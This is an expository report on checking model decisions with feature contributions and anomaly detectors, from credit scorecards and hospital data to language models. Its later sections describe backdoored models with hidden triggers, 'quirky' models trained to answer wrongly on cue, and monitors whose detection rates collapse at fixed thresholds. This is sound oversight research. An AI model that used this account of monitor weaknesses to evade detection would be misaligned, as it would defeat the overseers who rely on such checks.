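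Lundberg and colleagues compare patterns by grouping people with similar contributions. Contributions all have the same unit, which avoids the problem of scale that nearest-neighbour checks have with raw inputs. The benefit depends on the model and the measure of distance. If points rise in a straight line with each input, every contribution is a rescaled input. The Mahalanobis distance already adjusts for scale, so it would flag the same applicants whether applied to the contributions or the inputs.

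### Changes across a population

A lender can also look for changes in contributions across thousands of applicants. Carlos Mougan's thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, develops a detector for this. The detector calculates contributions for old cases kept out of training and for new ones, then trains a second classifier to tell old from new by the contributions alone. It finds a change only if the classifier does better than chance, in which case the classifier's weights point to the inputs responsible.

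The thesis gives artificial examples in which simpler tests fail. In one, two inputs are independent in the old data and have a correlation of 0.2 in the new data, and the model predicts their product. With 50,000 cases in each set, separate tests on each input found no difference (p = 0.33 and 0.60), because each input's distribution had not changed. The same tests on the contributions detected the change (p below 10⁻¹⁴⁰). A lender might face this kind of change if high incomes and high card balances began to occur together.

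Contributions can reveal a change that doesn't show up in the predictions. In another example, the model adds two inputs. The first moves from the range 0–1 to 1–2 while the second moves the other way, which changes the distribution of the contributions but not of the predictions. The distribution of the predictions can't change unless that of the contributions does, because each prediction is the sum of its contributions plus a constant. Testing contributions can also avoid a false alarm. When Mougan shifted an input that had no bearing on the outcome, a test on that input detected the shift, but tests on predictions and contributions did not.

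Mougan then compared monitors as the amount of change increased. The figures below are correlations between each monitor's reading and the amount of change, so 1 is ideal. The comparison used a US income data set, and the new group was an ethnic group missing from the training data.

| What the monitor compares | Rising correlation between two inputs | Rising share of a new group, logistic regression | Rising share of a new group, boosted trees |
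|---|---|---|---|
| Each input separately | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| All inputs, with a classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Predictions, by the distance between distributions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, with a classifier | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Ranking of inputs by importance | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Contributions, with a classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Contributions did well in every column, but they were only slightly better than predictions in the first and no better than single inputs in the others. The 0.18 for all inputs is probably due to the choice of classifier. Mougan's detector was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and so can't separate two groups that differ only in a correlation. A more flexible classifier might have detected the change from the inputs alone.

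The detector has a clearer advantage in showing where to look. Mougan trained models on Californian census data from 2014 and applied them to 2018 data from other states. Contributions differed most in Puerto Rico when the models predicted income, mainly for place of birth, and most in Kansas when they predicted a long commute. A test on inputs alone could not make this distinction for variables that both models share, because it does not measure how each model uses them.

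None of this shows that the model has started to make more mistakes. Mougan tested that separately on eight data sets. He sorted each by one variable, trained a model on the middle third, and measured how closely each monitor followed the model's real error across the whole range. The contribution monitor followed it less closely than a standard test on the inputs for five of six kinds of model, and tied on the sixth. With decision trees, for example, its average discrepancy was 0.77, against 0.52 for the input test. Training the model repeatedly on resampled data and measuring how much the predictions vary worked better than contributions for all six. Results differed a lot between data sets, so the small gaps mean little, but the tests gave no sign that a shift in contributions is a good measure of lost accuracy.

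The thesis also acknowledges that this detector, like monitors of inputs, can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes until outcomes are known. Once some loans have ended, the lender could train a second model on them and compare the two models' contributions for the same applicants. In an artificial test of this comparison, two inputs swapped roles, and the contributions showed the change even though the distributions of inputs, outcomes and predictions did not.

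### Faults that an average conceals

Contributions are more useful for finding mistakes when outcomes are known. Lundberg and colleagues divided a model's error among its inputs, instead of its prediction, so a positive contribution meant an input had increased the error. Their model predicted how long operations would take, using records of 147,000 procedures at a hospital. They trained it on the first year of records and simulated its use over the next three years.

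Two-thirds of the way through the records, the researchers swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The model's overall error did not noticeably change, presumably because those rooms accounted for a small part of the work, but the contribution of the room 6 label changed sharply. The method also revealed two problems the researchers had not introduced. One was a temporary fault in the hospital's record system, which showed up as a spike in the error from the general anaesthesia variable. The other concerned atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Information about it reduced the error at first, but gradually became less useful and eventually increased the error. The researchers traced this to new technology and staffing changes, which had altered how long a treatment for the disorder took.

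The method requires knowing the actual outcome. A hospital knows within hours how long an operation lasted, but a lender may wait years for a default. The method also can't prevent a single wrong prediction, because calculating an input's contribution to the error requires knowing the error first. It is useful for detecting a small fault that repeats over many procedures, since the fault shows up in one input's contributions even when it can't be seen in the total error.

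A model can also have a fault that causes no errors in testing. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined an image classifier that was very good at recognising horses in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They used a technique that measures how much each pixel contributes to the output, and for some horse pictures the contribution came mainly from the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag there, a line of text that distinguished them from other pictures. When the researchers cut out the tag, the classifier's evidence for a horse weakened greatly. When they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

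Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Reading the maps one by one takes too long for a large collection, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had software group similar maps together. For horses, it found four groups:

- maps centred on a horse and rider;
- maps centred on a source tag in upright pictures;
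- maps centred on hurdles and other riding equipment;
- maps centred on a source tag in wide pictures.

The same procedure showed that a neural network recognised some aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added at the edges to make the pictures square. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the maps by hand.

A contribution check probably would not have flagged the tag. The check looks for contributions that are unusual compared with past decisions, and a pattern found in about a fifth of horse pictures is not unusual. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it by looking for groups rather than outliers. A person then had to recognise that a source tag is a bad reason to see a horse, and experiments that cut out the tag and pasted it into other pictures confirmed that the classifier depended on it. The classifier's answers on the tagged pictures were also right, so a flag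 on one of them would have been a false alarm about that decision, even though it pointed to a serious fault in the model.

The same fault can affect software meant to catch unusual cases. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), every detector examined relied on the wrong parts of an image at least some of the time, each in its own way. Combining several detectors reduced the problem. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann and colleagues extended the work to models that learn from unlabeled data, on which developers often build other systems. They attribute the effect less to the data than to the learning method, which can keep a model from using the right features even when data are plentiful. So a lender can't assume that a larger sample will fix a range check that reacts to the wrong things.

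### Can contributions show that a decision was wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that popular explanation methods give too little reason to overturn a particular decision. For instance, LIME might show that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances, which seems absurd. They prove that such a conflict between an explanation and common sense, even when common sense is right, only establishes that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant. The decision on the applicant may still be correct.

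The counterexample uses a single input x between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment is x, and the lender wants to approve people whose probability is at least 0.5. The model's estimate instead rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as x goes to 1. At x = 0.6, the model estimates 0.8 and approves the applicant. LIME would accurately report that raising x lowers the model's estimate, even though raising x increases the true probability. The explanation is faithful and exposes a real defect, but the model's decisions are correct for this applicant and for everyone whose x is within 0.1 of theirs.

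The formal results cover LIME, counterfactuals and Anchors, a method that looks for a few conditions sufficient to fix the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues discuss Shapley values only in passing, saying they believe a wider analysis would reach the same conclusion. Their own example supports this. If x is spread evenly, the model's average estimate is 0.5. At both x = 0.1 and x = 0.9, the estimate is 0.2, so the contribution is −0.3 and the model refuses. The size of the contribution doesn't distinguish the correct refusal at x = 0.1, where the true probability is 0.1, from the badly wrong one at x = 0.9, where the true probability is 0.9.

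The same is true of applicant D, since a real income of that size would produce identical figures. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues more generally that such methods by default explain the model rather than the world.

That objection is strong against reversing a decision because of its contributions, but much weaker against holding it for review. A doctor can order a blood test because of a high temperature without believing that the temperature proves an infection. A flag would be useful if decisions with large contributions were wrong more often than others, and a counterexample can't show how often they are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a nearby error may be a starting point for a challenge, but they call it a very weak signal because most models have errors somewhere.

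In their example from real data, the researchers trained a decision tree on 1,000 German credit records. It refused one applicant for requesting 1,344 but would have accepted the same applicant for requesting 1,382. The tree was only 68% accurate, while approving everyone would have been right 70% of the time. The researchers included it as an example of an overfitted model, one that has learned accidental patterns in its training data. Strange explanations are easy to find in such a model, and the example doesn't show how common they are in a good one.

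Many sound decisions are likely to include large contributions. A scorecard gives an answer many points because that answer separated good accounts from bad ones in the past, so a large contribution is often strong evidence. Some large contributions also cancel out. Suppose a lender records an applicant's total income, including a one-off bonus, and also records the bonus separately. The bonus is unrelated to repayment, but a good model subtracts it to find regular income. Someone with average regular income and a bonus worth 30 points would receive +30 for income and −30 for the bonus. Both contributions are large even though the model is working properly. *Feature salience* (2026) notes that attribution methods systematically give importance to inputs like the bonus, which carry no information about the outcome on their own.

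Errors can also inflate contributions, as D's extra zero did, but the range check could detect that error just as easily. The lender needs to know how many errors the contribution check detects that the range check misses.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose better evidence for challenging a decision, including corrections to the file. They would let people see their data and test the model with alternative values, so C could enter the correct payment record and see the refusal become an approval. An applicant could also present relevant information that the model never used, such as proof that their inquiries all came from comparing mortgages.

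The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying only choices such as the random starting point, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve. The right answer is the same for all of them, so at least 30 are wrong. If the lender's own model is effectively a random draw from the same procedure, the chance that it is wrong about this applicant is at least 30%. The chance could be higher because all 100 could be wrong together. They probably would be for C, since each would receive the same false late payment.

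Measuring disagreement between models is a check, not an explanation. Unlike a contribution check, it estimates the chance that a particular decision is wrong, provided that the data are correct. It also resembles the resampling method that tracked actual error better than contributions did in Mougan's tests. A lender that has the resources to train many models might therefore do better to flag disagreement than a dominant contribution. Freiesleben and colleagues' conclusion doesn't much help the case for explanations either, because the methods they criticise are the ones that firms usually offer as explanations.

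### An experiment on single decisions

The monitoring studies support using contributions to search for faults across many decisions, especially when outcomes are known and someone can investigate the results. None measured how often an individual decision with an unusually large contribution was wrong. The lender could find out by comparing flagged decisions with similar unflagged ones.

A test of the contribution check should fix the reference case, the grouping of variables and the threshold in advance. Researchers then pair each decision the check flags with an unflagged one that has nearly the same score and the same result on the range check. Reviewers compare both files with the original documents, without knowing which was flagged, and count the errors that would have changed the decision. Without the matching, the contribution check could get credit for errors that the range check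 had already caught, or for cases that were just close to the cut-off.

Such a trial would be fairly large. If 3% of the unflagged decisions and 6% of the flagged ones were wrong, the lender would need about 750 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only 4% of the flagged decisions were wrong, it would need more than 5,000 of each, and the contribution check would hardly be worth running.

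This trial would find errors in the data, but not cases in which the model made a bad decision from a correct file. It is better to start looking for those in a field where the true outcome of every case is soon known. A hospital that predicts how long operations will take could calculate the contributions to each prediction beforehand, then check whether operations with one dominant contribution have larger errors than others with similar predictions and equally ordinary inputs. It could do this from its existing records, without reviewers.

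In either trial, the researchers should repeat the analysis with a different reference case and with some variables split or merged. If flagged decisions are wrong more often under only one of these arrangements, the result may be an artifact of the check's setup.

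## Can contributions be checked inside language models?

Suppose the invented lender replaces its scorecard with a language model that reads an applicant's letter, bank statements and credit file, then answers "approve" or "refuse". US bank supervisors left this kind of model out of their 2026 guidance, so the lender would have to design its own checks rather than simply reuse the scorecard's.

A range check compares a value with a familiar range, but letters have no lowest or highest value. The lender can't compare the letter with the model's training data either, because the data runs to trillions of words and developers often keep it secret. Even with access, the lender would learn little, since almost any letter resembles something in a collection that large.

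A contribution check needs components. The scorecard has five, and everyone at the lender knows their names. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model from Meta with 32 layers, each layer passes 4,096 numbers, called activations, to the next for every token (a word or piece of a word). These activations have no agreed names. If all 4,096 contributed equally, the dominance share would be 0.02%, so the scorecard's 50% threshold would be useless.

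### Detecting a different process

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, proposed a check for models like this. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. In a set of trusted cases, it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond stays where it is. In a new case it predicts the same picture, but perhaps because a robber will swap the diamond for a fake. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to flag the second prediction because a different process produced it, without requiring a person to understand either process.

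ARC states the problem in a way that also applies to a scorecard. Let f(x) be a number describing the output for input x, such as a credit score, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, ARC asks how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary in the trusted cases. For applicant B, all 80 points come from the scorecard's usual addition, but a language model can reach the same output in many ways.

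This is different from a range check. ARC points out that a model might process an ordinary input abnormally, or an outlier normally.

ARC also sketches a cautious rule for flagging approvals. Suppose the lender's model approves trusted applicants by four mechanisms, which account for 60%, 30%, 9.5% and 0.5% of approvals. The lender doesn't know which mechanisms are bad, but believes that bad ones account for at most 1% of approvals. Any set of mechanisms that covers at least 99% of approvals could therefore be the complete set of good ones. Every such set includes the first three mechanisms, but one set leaves out the fourth, so the rule flags new approvals that come from the fourth mechanism and passes those that come from the other three.

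The fourth mechanism might be a sound way to judge a rare kind of income, in which case the flag would be a false alarm. ARC acknowledges a more serious version of this problem. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, the check may flag a clever new defence against robbers as readily as it flags tampering with the cameras.

To apply the rule, software would have to break a model's behaviour down into mechanisms. ARC hoped to do this with mathematical explanations that a computer could find and test even if no person could read them, but said it did not yet have an adequate definition of such explanations. Experimenters have mostly used a cruder substitute, recording the model's internal activity on trusted cases and treating statistical outliers as signs of a different process.

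### Building a detector

The developer first chooses what to record. They could record the activations in one or more layers, either at the last token or averaged over the whole text. They could also record each component's estimated effect on the answer, which is closer to a contribution.

Next, the developer runs the model on trusted cases and fits a reference distribution to the recordings. The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations, requires about 8.4 million covariances for 4,096 activations. A lender with a few thousand trusted cases can't estimate that many separately, so the software has to simplify, for instance by keeping only the directions in which the trusted cases vary. Local outlier factor avoids the covariances by comparing each new case with its nearest trusted neighbours.

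The choice of reference cases can determine the result. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines detectors for prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. With one model, the detection rate for a fixed set of prompts ranged from 0% to 100% when only the reference data changed, while the overall area under the curve stayed fairly stable.

The software then scores each new case by its distance from the reference distribution, often combining scores from several layers. Finally, the developer sets a threshold. A simple method is to set aside some trusted cases and use their highest score. With m independent cases, the probability that the actual false alarm rate is above α is (1 − α)ᵐ. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, the developer needs 0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, or at least 59 cases, as Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. A limit of 1% requires at least 299 cases.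 The guarantee holds only if later cases come from the same population as the trusted ones.

False alarms add up across documents, as they do across variables. If each file has ten documents and each document has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the check will flag about 40% of sound files.

### Alice and Bob

To test such detectors, researchers need a model known to use two different processes. Mallen and Belrose (2023) made some by training "quirky" language models on 12 datasets. The models learned to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer as accurately as they could when "Alice" appeared. EleutherAI's *mad research update* explains that Bob always uses the same unreliable method, which sometimes gives the right answer. For addition, Bob's method raises the first digit of the sum by one, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. An early detector separated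 the untruthful behaviour from the rest with an area under the curve of 0.94.

Every trusted prompt in that test contained the name "Alice", so a detector could succeed just by registering that the name was missing. To make this harder, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. The trusted cases came from the easiest quarter of the questions and used four Alice-like names. The test cases came from the hardest quarter and used twelve other names of each kind. When the researchers compared the two versions with one model and one detector, the additional names made detection worse, or no better, on every task except modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock).

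They trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried several kinds of recording:

- the activations in each layer;
- the estimated effect on the yes-or-no answer of replacing the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, with its average;
- the estimated effect of similar replacements on a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the model's answer from its activations;
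- features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once;
- the change in the answer when software rephrased the question.

Of the quantities recorded, the effects of attention heads are most similar to the scorecard's contributions, with the average as the reference case. Depending on what they recorded, the researchers scored cases by Mahalanobis distance, by local outlier factor, or by simpler rules such as counting active features that had never been active on a trusted case.

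The table shows the area under the curve for separating Bob-like from Alice-like cases, both averaged over detectors and for the best detector on each task.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
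| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Detection was good on arithmetic and erratic elsewhere. Some of the failures occurred where there was no second process to find, because Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently on hemispheres, sentence pairs or science questions. The science questions were also badly unbalanced, since the answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy ones and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. But detection was also poor on populations and sentiment, where Llama had learned both behaviours.

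A lender also couldn't count on getting the scores in the "best" columns, because nobody knows which detector is best until the test is over. For Mistral's judgements about sentence pairs, the local outlier factor scored 0.96 on the effects of attention heads and 0.51 on raw activations. For sentiment, the same two detectors scored 0.43 and 0.66. Averaged over all tasks, both scored about 0.85 on Mistral, and the one using raw activations did slightly better on Llama (0.76 against 0.73). Measuring contributions instead of activations therefore brought no general improvement, and simply combining the two didn't help either.

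Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test cases did better, and the best averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. A lender could use such a detector to review last month's decisions, but not to stop the first bad one. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. They say the methods may suit low-stakes uses but need to improve before anyone relies on them for high-stakes ones.

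A detector could score perfectly in this experiment and still flag many correct answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half with Alice's method and half with Bob's, and that Alice is always right and Bob is right half the time. A perfect detector flags all 500 of Bob's answers, which include all 250 mistakes but also 250 of the 750 correct answers, a false alarm rate of 33%. The real detectors did separate the two methods when both gave the same answer. With Mistral's activations and the Mahalanobis distance, the area under the curve was 0.83 on those questions and 0.79 on questions where the methods disagreed. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to detect a different process, so this is a success by that standard, but an overseer who wants to stop wrong decisions would consider many of those flags false alarms.

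### Newer detectors

The best result since then comes from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), which measures whether a new case and trusted cases depend on the same parts of the model, instead of looking for outliers among activations. The software makes many small random changes to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. After each change, it measures how much the probability the model gives its original answer to the new case has changed, and does the same for the known answers to the trusted cases. If the model uses the same parts for both, the probabilities tend to rise and fall together, so the software flags the new case when the correlation is low.

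The researchers tested this mainly on backdoors, which are responses someone has trained a model to give only when a certain trigger is present. In one test, a language model replied with a hostile sentence if a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer, and answered normally otherwise. The Mahalanobis distance between activations scored 0.55, barely above chance, and the best of the four older detectors scored 0.76. The new method scored 0.98, and at least 0.98 in every other language-model backdoor test in the paper.

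This is a large improvement on a problem where most older detectors failed, but not yet on the tasks where Johnston and colleagues' detectors failed. On quirky models, Lyons Keenan and colleagues report results only for addition. Their method separated Alice from Bob perfectly on test questions as easy as the training questions, but older detectors had already done this on harder questions. A planted backdoor also changes behaviour abruptly, whereas a language model that misreads a bank statement may be using the same mechanisms as when it reads one correctly.

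The method is also slower. It took about 26 seconds per case with Llama 3.1 8B on one H100 graphics processor, so checking 10,000 applications would take about three days. That is practical for a lender deciding on loans but not for a company running a busy chatbot. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that needs little computation, then using theirs only on the suspicious cases. They also note that in the trusted cases, the model's process must have been normal, not just its answer. In a test with images, contaminating 5% of the trusted set with the backdoor they were looking for lowered one version's score from 0.98 to 0.93.

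Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how neural networks work, used to aim mainly to understand them fully. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, it now gives more weight to near-term safety work, including monitors that inspect a model's activations. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring only their text is riskier. This makes a working detector more valuable, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

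### When a large contribution is normal

Mingjie Sun and colleagues found in 2024 that a few activations inside a language model can be as much as 100,000 times larger than the others. These activations tend to occur at particular places, such as the first token, and keep nearly the same value whatever the text is about. Setting them to zero stopped the model from working properly, but replacing them with their average values changed almost nothing, because the model was using them as constants.

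The size of such an activation's contribution therefore depends on the reference case. If the reference were zero, the activation would dominate every case, and the dominance share would be close to 100% for both good and bad decisions. Using the activation's average as the reference would bring its contribution close to zero, so the check could detect changes in the other activations.

Much of a language model's ordinary prediction also depends on activations that are strong but less extreme. Each layer contains neurons, and each neuron produces one activation. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a language model on each run. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. They found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th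 percentile or below its 3rd. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, about 120 will be above their own 97th percentile on an average token, so a check that flagged each of these would flag every text.

A second complication is that a component's direct contribution can differ from its causal importance, which is how the answer changes when someone removes the component. On a scorecard, the two are the same. If income contributes +60 and the lender replaces it with the average, the score falls by 60. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer in a language model, a later layer partly compensated. They called this the Hydra effect. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda later found similar compensation after removing single attention heads. It varied a lot between prompts and was usually incomplete, though sometimes the model overcompensated.

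Suppose an attention head adds 5 units to the score for "approve", and removing it makes later layers add 4 more units. Its direct contribution is 5, but its causal importance is only 1. A check based on direct contribution might flag the head as dominant even though the model would have produced nearly the same score without it. Such a check could also miss an important head, because a head that adds nothing directly may supply information that later layers need.

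Models seem to have similar backup for facts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. One neuron's large contribution to a correct answer therefore doesn't show that the answer depended on it. Causal importance measures dependence better, but measuring it exactly takes a lot of compute because each component needs a new run. Johnston and colleagues used a faster approximation for attention heads.

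### Which components to measure

Neurons are the internal units most like the lines of a scorecard. Each neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to a running total that passes from layer to layer. These contributions add up exactly, but later layers process the total in more complicated ways.

Many researchers stopped trying to interpret individual neurons because a single neuron could seem to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly to separate such mixtures. In October 2026, however, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern models are understandable without sparse autoencoders. Counting positive and negative activations separately,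 Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes. For instance, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata accepts that the exact number is uncertain and cares more about whether the things that share a neuron are related.

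Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" when the text is about either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects have little in common, but the neuron's contribution is the same, so it is easier to interpret for a contribution check than the texts that activate it would suggest.

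Checks on neurons get harder as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), an anonymous reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within a 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A larger model therefore has many more active neurons on each token, so one is more likely to be unusual by accident.

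Larger models may also split a general feature into several specific ones. Cammarata found that a small image network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for particular cars. Splitting can lower the dominance share, as it did with the scorecard's income line.

Names for neurons would help a reviewer more than they would help the detector. The detector only needs a stable pattern for comparison, which raw activations can supply. A reviewer who receives a flag needs to know where to look, and "unusually strong activity in neurons about bankruptcy" is a better lead than a distance of 41.7 in layer 19. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap also used selected neurons to detect harmful text. These generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers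 trained on labelled examples. So it seems sensible to use whatever recordings work best for detection, and neurons to describe what was detected.

### A detector fixed in advance

Most results for internal detectors are areas under the curve, but an overseer has to choose one threshold before the cases arrive. Gao tested monitors under this condition, setting each threshold on separate data and requiring a detection rate of at least 80%. The monitors were classifiers trained on labelled examples, which gives them an advantage over anomaly detectors.

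The monitors had areas under the curve of 0.96 for recognising high-stakes requests and 0.93 for predicting when a model would refuse to answer. With false alarms limited to 5%, they caught only 64% and 72% of the cases. A third test involved predicting whether an AI agent would follow an instruction planted in the material it was reading. One monitor had an area under the curve of 0.92 but caught none of 38 cases at the 5% limit. When Gao allowed 10% false alarms, two other monitors had false alarm rates of 19% and 20%, because the test cases differed from those used to set the threshold. A fourth test had only 23 independent normal cases for setting a threshold, too few even for the 10% limit, so Gao did not set one.

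A convincing test of mechanistic anomaly detection would apply the same discipline to wrong decisions. The developers would use one group of tasks to choose the layers, the recordings, the scoring rule and the method for setting the threshold, then keep these choices fixed. For each new task, they could fit the reference distribution to trusted cases but not use known mistakes. The new tasks should contain errors that the model makes by itself as well as planted ones. A flag on a correct answer would count as a false alarm even if the model had reached it in a strange way.

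The lender could run such a test on questions about its files that have verifiable answers. It could develop the detector on tasks such as finding the applicant's income and counting late payments, then test it on checking whether every account in the file belongs to the applicant. The test would need to include enough mistakes to measure the detection rate. If the detector caught 32 of 40, the rate would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 64% to 91%. As with a range check, the detector should also catch more mistakes than a simpler method, such as reviewing the same number of the model's least confident answers.

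## How many flags are harmless, and who is held up by them?

To work out what share of flags will be benign, a lender needs to know the check's detection rate, its false alarm rate, and the share of decisions that are wrong. Sound decisions usually far outnumber wrong ones, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more benign flags than useful ones.

Suppose the invented lender makes 100,000 decisions a year, and 2% of them are wrong. Its check has a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, so it flags 1,200 of the 2,000 wrong decisions and 4,900 of the 98,000 sound ones. About 20% of the 6,100 flagged decisions are wrong, and the check misses 800 wrong decisions.

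If only 0.2% of decisions are wrong, the same check flags 120 wrong decisions and 4,990 sound ones. Only 2.3% of the 5,110 flagged decisions are now wrong, so a reviewer has to open about 43 files to find one. The check works as well as before, but there are fewer wrong decisions to find. A lender that improves its model can therefore expect its reviewers to open more files for each wrong decision they find.

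Adding a second check flags more sound decisions and catches more wrong ones. If two independent checks each flag 5% of sound decisions, together they flag 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, which is 9,555 benign flags in the first example. If each also independently catches 60% of the wrong decisions, together they catch 84%. If the lender instead held only the cases that both checks flag, it would have 245 benign flags but catch 36% of the errors. Range and contribution checks are unlikely to be independent, however, since an extreme income can trigger both, as it did for applicant B. Adding the second check would therefore probably produce fewer extra benign flags, and catch fewer extra errors, than the calculation suggests.

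### Setting the threshold

The lender can control the number of flags by moving the threshold. The table shows three invented settings for the same check, assuming 2% of decisions are wrong.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Wrong decisions flagged | Benign flags | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 1.5% | 800 | 1,470 | 2,270 |
| Middle | 60% | 5% | 1,200 | 4,900 | 6,100 |
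| Low | 80% | 15% | 1,600 | 14,700 | 16,300 |

The simplest rule is to choose the threshold by starting from review capacity. If reviewers can handle 2,500 cases a year, the lender needs a threshold close to the high one. It should leave some spare capacity, because flags don't arrive evenly and their number can rise when the applicants change. At the middle threshold, the lender gets about 24 flags per working day. Reviewers who can handle 25 will just keep up. If the number rises to 30, the backlog grows by five cases a day, and after 100 working days a newly flagged applicant waits 20 days for a review.

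Capacity doesn't show whether the lender has hired the right number of reviewers. For that, it needs to compare the cost of holding a sound decision, h, with the cost of missing a wrong one, m. If reviewers correct every error they see, a case with probability p of being wrong is worth holding when

p × m > (1 − p) × h, or p > h / (h + m)

If a missed error costs 15 times as much as a held sound decision, the lender should hold any case with more than a 1 in 16 chance of being wrong. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one is worthwhile, because it catches 400 more errors and holds 3,430 more sound decisions, about nine for each error. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one is not worthwhile, because it also catches 400 more errors but holds 9,800 more sound decisions, about 25 for each error. A lender that looked only at the average across all flags at the low threshold,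 about nine sound decisions held for each error caught, could easily conclude that the low threshold was acceptable.

The result also depends on how well the reviewers recognise wrong decisions. If they recognise only half of those they see, the middle threshold holds about 17 additional decisions for each additional error corrected, and the high threshold becomes the better choice.

Delays and wrong decisions often harm different people. A lender that counts only its own losses will give little weight to the applicant who loses a flat while waiting for a loan. It will also undercount the harm from a wrong refusal, most of which falls on the person refused.

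### Michigan's fraud findings

These calculations assume that a flag leads to a review. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software called MiDAS turn flags into findings of fraud. MiDAS opened to claimants in October 2013, and the agency switched off its automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between records, such as the wages an employer had reported and the weeks for which a claimant had drawn benefits, rather than using range or contribution checks.

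The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), describes what followed. The software sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 days on paper. If no reply arrived in time, the rules required a finding that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. The program could not assess intent. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, and could intercept tax refunds and garnish wages. Some of the plaintiffs had moved house, or had stopped checking their online accounts after their benefits ended.

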